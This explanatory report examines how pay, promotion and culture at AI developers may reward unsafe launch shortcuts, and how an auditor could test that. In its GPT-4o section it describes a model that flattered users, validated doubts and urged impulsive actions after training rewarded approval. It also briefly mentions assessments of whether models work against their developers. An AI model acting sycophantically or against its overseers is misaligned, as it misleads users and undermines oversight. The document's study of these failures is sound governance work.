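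If anything, removing the six-month minimum for vesting slightly reduces what a new employee could lose by objecting to a launch. Suppose Ines's company gives a new tester $1.92 million in shares that vest monthly over four years, or $40,000 a month. She objects to a launch and loses her job after five months. With the minimum, she leaves with no shares. Without it, she keeps $200,000 worth. Either way she loses the other $1.72 million, which is most of what objecting could cost her.

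### A model that flattered its users

The fullest public account of a launch decision at an AI developer concerns an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave far more detail.

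The sycophancy began in model training, where several "reward signals" score the model's responses. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through the usual checks.

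1. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
2. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and they seemed to like it.
3. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about tone and style, and their testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.
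4. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

The testers' impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update. OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

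The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the basis of the new training signal. A model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to do well on such a test. The expert testers were judging something else, so their doubts were more informative than the company recognised. OpenAI hoped for helpful answers but rewarded agreeable ones, which is an example of Kerr's folly.

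It's unclear whether the launch was an unsafe shortcut. OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the model fell short of the company's standard. But no safety gate required a test for sycophancy, so nobody needed a waiver. The launch was an override if the testers had recorded a safety objection. OpenAI mentions only their "subjective flags", which could mean a formal objection or a remark in a chat channel. Testers may also find something slightly off before most launches, including those that go well. Without a count of those launches, the warning looks clearer now than it would have in April.

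Neither account links the decision to anybody's bonus or promotion. The evidence supports the conclusion that the company relied on a misleading measure, as BP did with injury rates, but it would be a guess to say that anyone was rewarded for ignoring the testers.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates. On paper these changes make testers' doubts count for much more, but their effect depends partly on what the person deciding on a launch stands to lose by listening to those doubts.

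### Five per cent more users

In late 2025, OpenAI's staff had a new target for how much people used ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that as early as March, company leaders were getting puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with the chatbot. By October, OpenAI had a safer version. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", citing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

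Four anonymous employees with access to the company's internal chat described the message. Their accounts are easier to check than impressions of the mood would be, because the announcement was written and every colleague could read it. The Decoder connects the goal to OpenAI's need for rapid growth to support a valuation of about $500 billion.

In December, Altman sent a "code red" memo about improving ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that he also promised a new reasoning model within a week, one that beat Google's Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations. He wanted "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism inferred that OpenAI was relying more on user feedback even if the models became more sycophantic. But user signals can also reveal bad answers, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI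 had also said after the April episode that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

A company-wide goal rewards individual employees only if their reviews, bonuses or standing depend on it, and no public information connects the 5% goal to any of these. If there was a connection, employees who made the chatbot less flattering may have hurt their own reviews. An auditor could check fairly quickly by reading the ChatGPT team's goals and performance reviews for the last quarter of 2025.

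### Days instead of months

Reports of shortened testing relate more directly to unsafe shortcuts. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful.

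In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days to assess models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

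A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, but automated tests are best at finding problems that somebody has already thought of, which may not include an ability that takes testers two months to find. To settle whether OpenAI took a shortcut, an auditor would need lists of the planned and completed tests and the reason for each difference. Both newspapers' sources could say how rushed they felt, but their accounts are weaker evidence of how the rush affected the testing.

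IBTimes UK reports that by November 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson had told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. At about the same time, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios they feared their leaders would put profit before safety. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. It adds that a former OpenAI safety employee called the company's safety culture inherently broken and wanted AI companies to bring in safety experts from aviation and nuclear engineering. Axios had more than two dozen sources in all, but that isn't the number who expressed the fear about profit. Those who did were predicting what executives would do, so their fear is evidence of mistrust more than of any past decision.

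### Whom colleagues celebrate

People also work for the respect of colleagues, which a pay plan doesn't show. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The interviews include the claim that people who build models are celebrated more than people who urge caution. If that is right, Ines would gain her colleagues' respect by launching on Thursday, while the biologists would gain none for finding nothing wrong.

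The claim is plausible, but the sample could easily exaggerate it. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff are over-represented. Only one of the twelve interviewees had worked at Anthropic, and Palisade had not yet published ten more interviews. Safety staff are well placed to notice when caution isn't praised, but they are also the group most likely to feel undervalued. People who build models might have the opposite complaint, that safety researchers get all the press attention.

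A company's growth may change what its employees admire in one another. Anthropic began as a small group of researchers worried about AI risk and now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic says it has sought to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Both accounts could be true, since a company can win customers by being careful while its newer staff care less about safety.

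There is no solid public evidence on how AI developers decide promotions. Nobody outside these companies knows what a promotion panel looks for, or whether release leads who delayed a launch advanced more slowly than those who didn't. Microsoft decided to include security in every employee's performance review. This is some evidence of what one large company wants to be seen to value, but not of whom it promotes. The gap matters because promotions determine who will approve the next generation of releases.

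### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in October 2026. They worked on teams focused on AI safety and on making models follow human intentions. OpenAI and the researchers give incompatible reasons for the firings, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which carries NPR's reporting, describes both accounts.

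Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that it implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that examined OpenAI's records of the attack. He said he was told, with no details and nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. All three called the stated reasons pretexts.

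OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations the three had made about working with outsiders and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both sides could be partly right. If someone broke a rule and was also an inconvenient critic, the question is whether OpenAI would have fired a less critical employee for the same breach. A fair test would compare these cases with others under the same policies, including breaches by staff who had never raised objections. Records from before the dispute became public would be more useful than what either side has written since.

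Colleagues will have drawn their own conclusions without waiting for such a test. According to Wang, the message to them was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If many of them believe this, they have a reason to keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The union carpenters reported less openness about injuries on sites that disciplined injured workers, and there is no obvious reason a software company would be different.

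Staff at these companies do speak up, however. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Six people told The Irish Times that some workers were urging top executives to pause until there were proper safeguards (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). But signing a letter with a thousand others is less risky than objecting alone to an upcoming launch, so a company whose staff openly dissent about the future of AI can still get very few objections to a particular release.

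### The companies' side

OpenAI argues for releasing models early and often, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Its reasoning is that no set of tests will find everything, so a company learns by releasing models in stages and fixing what goes wrong. The GPT-4o episode supports this up to a point, since use revealed within days what the tests had missed, and OpenAI reversed the update. The argument works for harms that show up quickly and can be undone. It's much weaker for the failures Ines's biologists are looking for, which may never come to light and which withdrawing the model wouldn't undo.

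The companies can also point to decisions that went against their commercial interests. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face attack was expensive, and in September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. Neither decision would be expected if launches were all that mattered at OpenAI. Anthropic told Axios that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but this is a promise and therefore weaker evidence.

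These decisions are good evidence that executives will sometimes accept a delay. But they came after a very public failure, when carrying on had also become riskier for the company, so they may be weak evidence of what executives would do in an ordinary quarter. They also do not show how the company treats individual employees who ask for delay. It would be useful to know who first proposed each pause, how early, and how those people's careers have gone since.

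### What one company can change alone

Executives often say they can't slow down unless their rivals do. The Irish Times describes three pressures on them in September 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to list their shares, they feared that an agreement to slow down would break competition law, and Chinese companies had produced competitive models. Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry slows down too.

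Extending the calculation in Ines's example shows when this reply is a good one. Her company gained $300,000 from launching on time and faced an expected loss of $1 million from the shortcut, so it should have waited. In the extended example, a rival developer faces the same gain and expected loss, and if only one company waits, the one that waits loses $3 million of business to the other.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
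|---|---|---|
| Ines's company waits | $0 | −$3 million |
| Ines's company launches | +$2.3 million | −$0.7 million |

Ines's company is better off launching whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both launch and each loses $700,000 on average. If both had waited, neither would have lost anything. Removing Ines's bonus wouldn't help the company here, because the company now has its own reason to take the shortcut. It needs a rule or an agreement that also binds its rival.

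However, the result depends on the $3 million. If less than $700,000 of business moves when a launch slips by two weeks, the company does better by waiting even if its rival doesn't, so it can change Ines's bonus on its own. "We can't slow down alone" is therefore partly a claim about how many customers leave during a short delay, which a company could check against its own past delays. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that the companies overestimate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally. He was talking about stopping development altogether, which would cost a company far more than finishing one test.

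The table also includes only the companies' own losses. If a failure mostly hurts other people, two developers could agree with each other and still test too little.

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a harsher kind of competition, in which several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, and so can giving teams better knowledge of how far along the others are. Both results assume that finishing first is enormously valuable. That is a reasonable worry about the most advanced systems, but it is a poor description of a routine update like the one to GPT-4o.

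A comparison of AI companies' written safety frameworks suggests that the companies have some room to improve them without waiting for each other. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. Competition can't be the whole reason for low scores if a competitor has already adopted each missing practice, although combining all the practices may be harder than adopting any one of them.

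The scoring also covers risk culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how staff notice, discuss and act on risk. A framework is weak evidence of risk culture, because a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could easily write a good paragraph about speaking up, and its staff would still judge it by what happened to the last person who did.

Some of the rewards described above have little to do with competition between AI developers. A company doesn't lose customers by giving written reasons when it dismisses a safety researcher, or by telling staff what counts towards promotion. OpenAI removed the threat to departing employees' shares in 2024 without waiting for other developers to act.

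## Setting the audit's question, standard and access

An auditor with access to a developer's records could answer many questions that outsiders can only guess at, such as whether release leads who delay a launch wait longer for promotion. Before the audit starts, the auditor and the company have to agree on the question, the standard, who will do the work, and what that person may see and publish. A company that wants a favorable result can get one by shaping these terms, without hiding any records.

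### Step 1: turn the worry into claims that could prove false

Most audits of this kind will start from a vague complaint, like California's about OpenAI's culture. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if all 80 happened as alleged, they would show that safeguards failed, but not that anybody gained by letting them fail.

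A claim is testable if it specifies a group, a comparison, a period and a result that would count against it. "Our culture rewards speed" specifies none of these. The claims below would suit Ines's company, and each covers the past three years.

| Subject | Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Release leads lose bonus money when they delay a launch to finish a safety test | Bonus letters show lower payments after such delays | Leads who delayed for a test got the same bonus as leads who launched on time |
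| Pay of approvers | People who can sign waivers earn more if the launch goes ahead | Their bonus terms depend on launches | Their bonus is the same whether they sign or refuse |
| Promotion | Leads who override safety objections win promotion more often than leads who delay | A higher promotion rate among leads with similar experience and products | An equal or lower rate, or a gap that also existed before the overrides |
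| Staff training | Trainers reward staff for clearing alarms quickly, whether or not they are right | Score sheets record only speed, and every practice alarm is false | Some drills contain a real fault, and staff pass by stopping work |
| Product targets | Teams that miss a usage or launch target for safety reasons get worse reviews | Managers mark these teams down and cite the target | Managers excuse the miss in writing, and ratings hold steady |
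| Dissent | Staff who file safety objections get lower ratings afterwards than similar colleagues | Ratings fall after the objection | Ratings stay level, or were already falling |

The promotion claim shows why definitions matter. A lead who overrides an objection in March, delays another launch in June and wins promotion in December could be counted in either group. The auditor could leave such people out, or look at the first promotion round after each decision, and the two methods may give different answers. It's safer to choose one before seeing any results, record the choice with the date, and give the board a copy. An auditor who chooses afterwards can find support for almost anything, as the investigators with 30,000 documents could have done.

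The last column is for positive evidence, because a lack of recorded overrides proves little, as the records before Challenger's last flight showed. A lead who delayed a launch and was still promoted is much better evidence against the promotion claim.

Auditors will also be tempted to test only the claims about pay, since bonus terms are written down and easy to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. They add that it is easy to audit what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. If an auditor clears the bonus plan and nobody examines promotions, the company can truthfully announce that its bonuses don't reward shortcuts, and readers will probably conclude that nothing else there does either.

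### Step 2: choose the standard

The claims describe rewards but don't establish which ones are unacceptable. An auditor would naturally start with the company's own safety framework, because it defines the shortcut. But the frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly cover who decides on a release and on what evidence. An auditor could use one to show that Ines should have waited for the test, but probably not that the company was wrong to give her the bonus.

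The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, mentions incentives directly. It sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support.

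Measure 8.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for a company to define four responsibilities. A large company is presumed to have done so properly if it assigns them roughly as follows.

- *Oversight* goes to a committee of the board or a similar independent body.
- *Ownership* of the risk goes to the executives who run research and products, and to managers below them.
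- *Support and monitoring* goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- *Assurance* goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the company's handling of risk is adequate.

The Measure separates people's jobs but not their pay. A chief risk officer with no product duties would satisfy it, yet could still receive a bonus for every launch.

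Measure 8.3 addresses the problem more directly. It requires a company to promote a healthy risk culture and to take steps so that people responsible for systemic risk approach it in "a reasoned and balanced" way. One of its seven examples of a healthy culture is that the company sets incentives, and gives staff enough independence, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.

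An auditor can't treat that example as a fixed test, because the Code offers it as one possible indicator and leaves a company free to point to other signs of a healthy culture. The Code also sets no limit on launch bonuses. The example refers to staff "involved in systemic risk assessment and mitigation", not to everyone who ships a product. That clearly includes Ines's biologists but may not include Ines, although she decides how long to wait for them. An auditor could argue that the wider duty in Measure 8.3 still covers her, because Measure 8.1 gives responsibility for risk to operational managers as well. That reading seems fair, but a company's lawyers would contest it.

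Another of the seven examples is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who take information about systemic risk to the authorities. The Code mentions demotion and negative evaluations as well as dismissal. An engineer who objects in a launch meeting has to rely on a vaguer example, that the company allows staff to challenge decisions.

Bank supervisors have gone further on pay. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). They require banks to adjust pay for all types of risk, and to time payments according to how long those risks take to appear. Banks must also set the pay of staff who control risk independently of the business those staff oversee. Ines's vice-president, who signs waivers and earns a bonus from the launch, would fail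 that last requirement. But meeting it isn't enough, since defaults rose at the American bank even though branch managers didn't share in the loan officers' volume bonus. The principles don't bind AI developers, so an auditor can apply them only if the company agrees.

Relevant US state laws mostly deal with employers punishing staff who report dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors. As signed, it doesn't require an outside audit. It forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act through certain channels. Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees in any industry who report in good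 faith a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they report it only to a supervisor. If a state also requires an outside audit of a developer's safety framework, the audit will cover pay only where the framework makes commitments about pay.

| Standard | Does it reach pay? | Does it reach promotion? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own framework | Only if the company wrote pay into it | Only if the company wrote promotion into it |
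| EU Code, Measure 8.3 | Yes, as an example and for risk staff | Partly, as an incentive or as retaliation |
| Bank pay principles | Yes, in detail | Hardly |
| California and Illinois whistleblower laws | Only pay cuts that punish a protected report | Only demotions or refusals that punish one |

Neither state's whistleblower law would stop Ines's company from paying her for Thursday's launch. A sensible auditor would therefore combine standards, using the company's framework to identify shortcuts, the bank principles to judge pay, and the Code and the whistleblower laws to judge how managers treated dissent. The standard for promotion is the weakest, so the company and the auditor will have to write their own. It could be a simple rule that delaying a launch to finish a required test never counts against a candidate.

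### Step 3: choose the auditor

A company's own audit team is the cheapest option and the quickest to set up. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that developers should have a team that checks how well they manage risk, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board. The team could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. Internal auditors know which meetings matter and can watch several promotion rounds instead of one. But the company's reward structure applies to them too. If they own shares, or if the chief executive influences their bonuses, someone else should check the part of the audit that covers those incentives.

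An outside firm is more independent, but how much it can find depends on its time and access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance.

1. *Limited* assurance takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says.
2. *Moderate* assurance takes months. The auditor reads release checklists, records of escalated concerns and decision records, and interviews staff in several departments.
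3. *High* assurance takes years, and the auditor may examine any decision and interview anyone relevant.
4. *Very high* assurance involves continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception.

With very high uncertainty, they estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the top two.

An audit of rewards needs at least moderate assurance, because an auditor at the limited level can't detect a gap between what documents prescribe and what people do. For example, a promotion panel may ignore a sound promotion policy. Even at the moderate level, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If a board suspects that executives are punishing dissenters and hiding it, the board needs an audit closer to the third level.

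Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that high assurance might become feasible in early 2027 if investment started soon. But many of the obstacles are technical, such as the difficulty of tracking every large training run, and don't affect an audit of promotions. A board could immediately give an auditor the right to read any personnel file and interview any employee.

The paper says an auditor needs to know what incentives the people who wrote a company's documents had. But its list of typical access for moderate assurance doesn't include pay or promotion files, so the auditor would have to ask for them specifically. Staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce co-wrote the paper. These organisations assess AI developers and may benefit if more companies commission such work.

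A regulator's great advantage is that it doesn't need the company as a customer, and it may have legal powers to demand documents. But it can enforce only existing law, and promotion hardly appears in any of the laws above. It may also have too few staff. When the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter published it, they backed a call to expand the EU AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They added that the office's existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, which left nobody to study what developers were doing.

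### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the company for future work has the same problem as Ines, because a favourable answer is worth money to them. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from one developer. Losing that client would cost the firm a quarter of its revenue if it earns $4 million in total, but only 2% if it earns $50 million. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the moderate level to have varied sources of revenue, disclose their terms, and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. At the high level, they say, the money must come from someone other than the audited company.

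The best evidence that this matters comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes how researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings checked again. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. A promotion panel's motives are also harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which inspectors can measure twice.

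OpenAI has paid earlier outside assessors in money or subsidised computing, and says the payment never depends on whether the results are positive, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm. That removes the direct incentive to report positive results, though an assessor may still want to be invited back. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its new assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that its client might buy could gain or lose more than its fee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for the new work.

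As a workable compromise, a board committee at Ines's company could hire the auditor, set the fee in advance, and commit to at least two audits. The executives whose bonuses the auditor is examining should have no power to cancel the second.

### Step 4: secure the files, the people and the right to publish

The auditor needs three kinds of access, and each is of limited use without the others.

- *Personnel records* should cover pay, bonus calculations, ratings and promotion decisions. They have to include unsuccessful candidates and people who left, because a file of successful candidates has no comparison group.
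- *Release records* should include dated test plans, completed tests, waivers, objections and the reasons for each decision.
- *Staff* must be free to speak to the auditor without asking a manager, and former staff need a release from any promise of silence.

Some of these release records probably exist already. Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026) quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times. An auditor who asked only for formal requests would miss those other cases. With records of all the delays, the auditor could find out who first raised each concern and what happened to those people at their next performance review.

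Personnel files also contain medical leave, complaints and family matters that the auditor doesn't need to see. Data protection laws in the EU and California cover employees and limit the use of personal data to what a purpose requires. The personnel department could therefore supply an extract that replaces names with codes, while a lawyer working for the board keeps the key. The auditor should compare a random sample of rows with the original files, in case the extract leaves somebody out. Codes give little protection in a small group, because if only one of five release leads was promoted in March, colleagues will know who it is. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" used in company mergers, a small group that sees the confidential material and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest.

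Access also includes enough time to examine the material. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers. An auditor of rewards who ran short of time would face the same choice, and most employees would probably not want an AI agent to read their personnel files.

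### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations. None of them is auditing staff rewards, and the "training incentives" in Apollo Research's planned report are the incentives that training gives models. The agreements are still the best public example of the terms an AI developer might offer an auditor working inside it.

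| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
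| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the work closest to an audit of shortcuts. Transluce may come closer with a second assessment, which it and OpenAI intend for early 2027 and which would cover how test results affect release decisions.

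The terms for talking to employees would weaken an audit of rewards the most. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may meet, although Apollo can suggest names (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

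These limits may be tolerable for a technical question about a model, because Apollo can run its own tests. But if one of Ines's biologists believed she had been denied a promotion for raising an objection, she could tell the auditor in confidence only if her employer had already approved her as a contact. She would also know that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October after disputes partly about their contact with outsiders.

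Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Such a rule is defensible, since employees may be mistaken or may reveal something that would help an attacker. But in an audit of rewards, if employees said that three leads had lost bonuses for delaying launches, the auditor could publish this only if the company confirmed it or pay records showed it. An auditor under this rule therefore needs access to pay records even more.

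OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for assessments of this kind and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek statements on what they learn informally. It gives assessors access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

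The assessors can also publicly describe the limits of their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. By December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Readers of Apollo's eventual reports will therefore know not to take them as a verdict on the whole company.

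### Terms for Ines's company

An auditor of rewards should insist on the same right to describe limits, and on three changes to the other terms. Staff should be able to contact the auditor privately. The auditor should be free to publish what several people independently report, even if the company disagrees, as long as it is published without names and labelled as testimony. The company should be able to correct factual errors and protect real secrets, but someone other than its executives should settle disputes.

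The contract should also specify the period the findings cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security hole, which an attacker could use as soon as it became public. But a company could abolish a launch bonus the week before publication and ask the auditor to report that no such bonus exists. The auditor should report what the company paid during the three years under audit and mention any later change separately.

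Finally, the contract has to specify what happens if the company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without adequate justification. At a minimum, if Ines's company withholds its promotion files, the auditors should list the promotion claim as untested in their report and include the company's reason beside it.

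## Testing documents and release records

Suppose Ines's company accepts these terms and hands over its files. Its bonus plans, promotion criteria and training material describe what it intends to reward, and its release records show what people did. The auditor can now test the claims fixed in advance, such as the claim that release leads lose bonus money when they delay a launch for a safety test. Bank supervisors and economists have run similar tests and met most of the problems that an AI developer's auditor will meet.

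### Coding the documents

In 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises Australia's banks and insurers, examined whether pay policies at 12 large institutions worked as intended. It asked for three years of contracts, scorecards, performance assessments and pay outcomes, along with the papers and minutes of the board committees that approved the pay. The records provided about 800 observations on some 280 senior roles, according to APRA's *Remuneration practices at large financial institutions* (2018).

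An auditor who copies this method first needs a list of the people who can speed up, delay or approve a release. Auditors can easily leave people off. Each of the 12 institutions had identified between 6 and 70 "material risk-takers", and APRA thought most had missed some. Ines belongs on her company's list even though she has no formal safety role.

The auditor then breaks each person's documents into clauses and records what each clause credits, how heavily, over what period, and who judges. Here is part of the result for Ines's company.

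| Document | What it credits | How heavily | Period | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-president's bonus plan | A launch this quarter | The whole bonus | Three months | Chief executive |
| Ines's review form | Launches | One line of five, with no line for tests | One year | Vice-president |
| Product team's target | More weekly users | Sets the team's bonus pool | Six months | Head of product |
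| Biologists' review form | "Sound judgement on risk" | One line of five | One year | The biologists, then their manager |
| Share grants | Staying at the company | About half of total pay | Four years | Nobody |

"Sound judgement on risk" is hard to classify because it could mean finishing a test or knowing when to skip one. Bank contracts can be more concrete. *Pay for Prudence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes research on targets that reward bankers for keeping their banks safe, such as a bonus for a satisfactory rating from the regulator. Bankers can't earn that bonus by rating themselves highly, because the regulator decides the rating.

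Two people should code the clauses separately. Suppose they sort 100 clauses into "launch" and "safety" and agree on 84. If each puts 80 clauses under "launch", they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance, which here is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5. A value of 0.5 suggests that the wording is ambiguous or the coders need clearer rules.

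An auditor also needs to calculate how much a clause can change a bonus. In APRA's sample, risk management made up 14% of the typical executive's bonus score, ranging from 5% to 25%, and some scorecards had as many as 20 measures. An executive who scored zero on risk but met every other target would still get 86% of the target bonus at a 14% weight, and 95% at a 5% weight. APRA found people with very poor risk scores who received more than 90%. One institution used the risk score to adjust all the other scores, so a poor risk score reduced the whole bonus.

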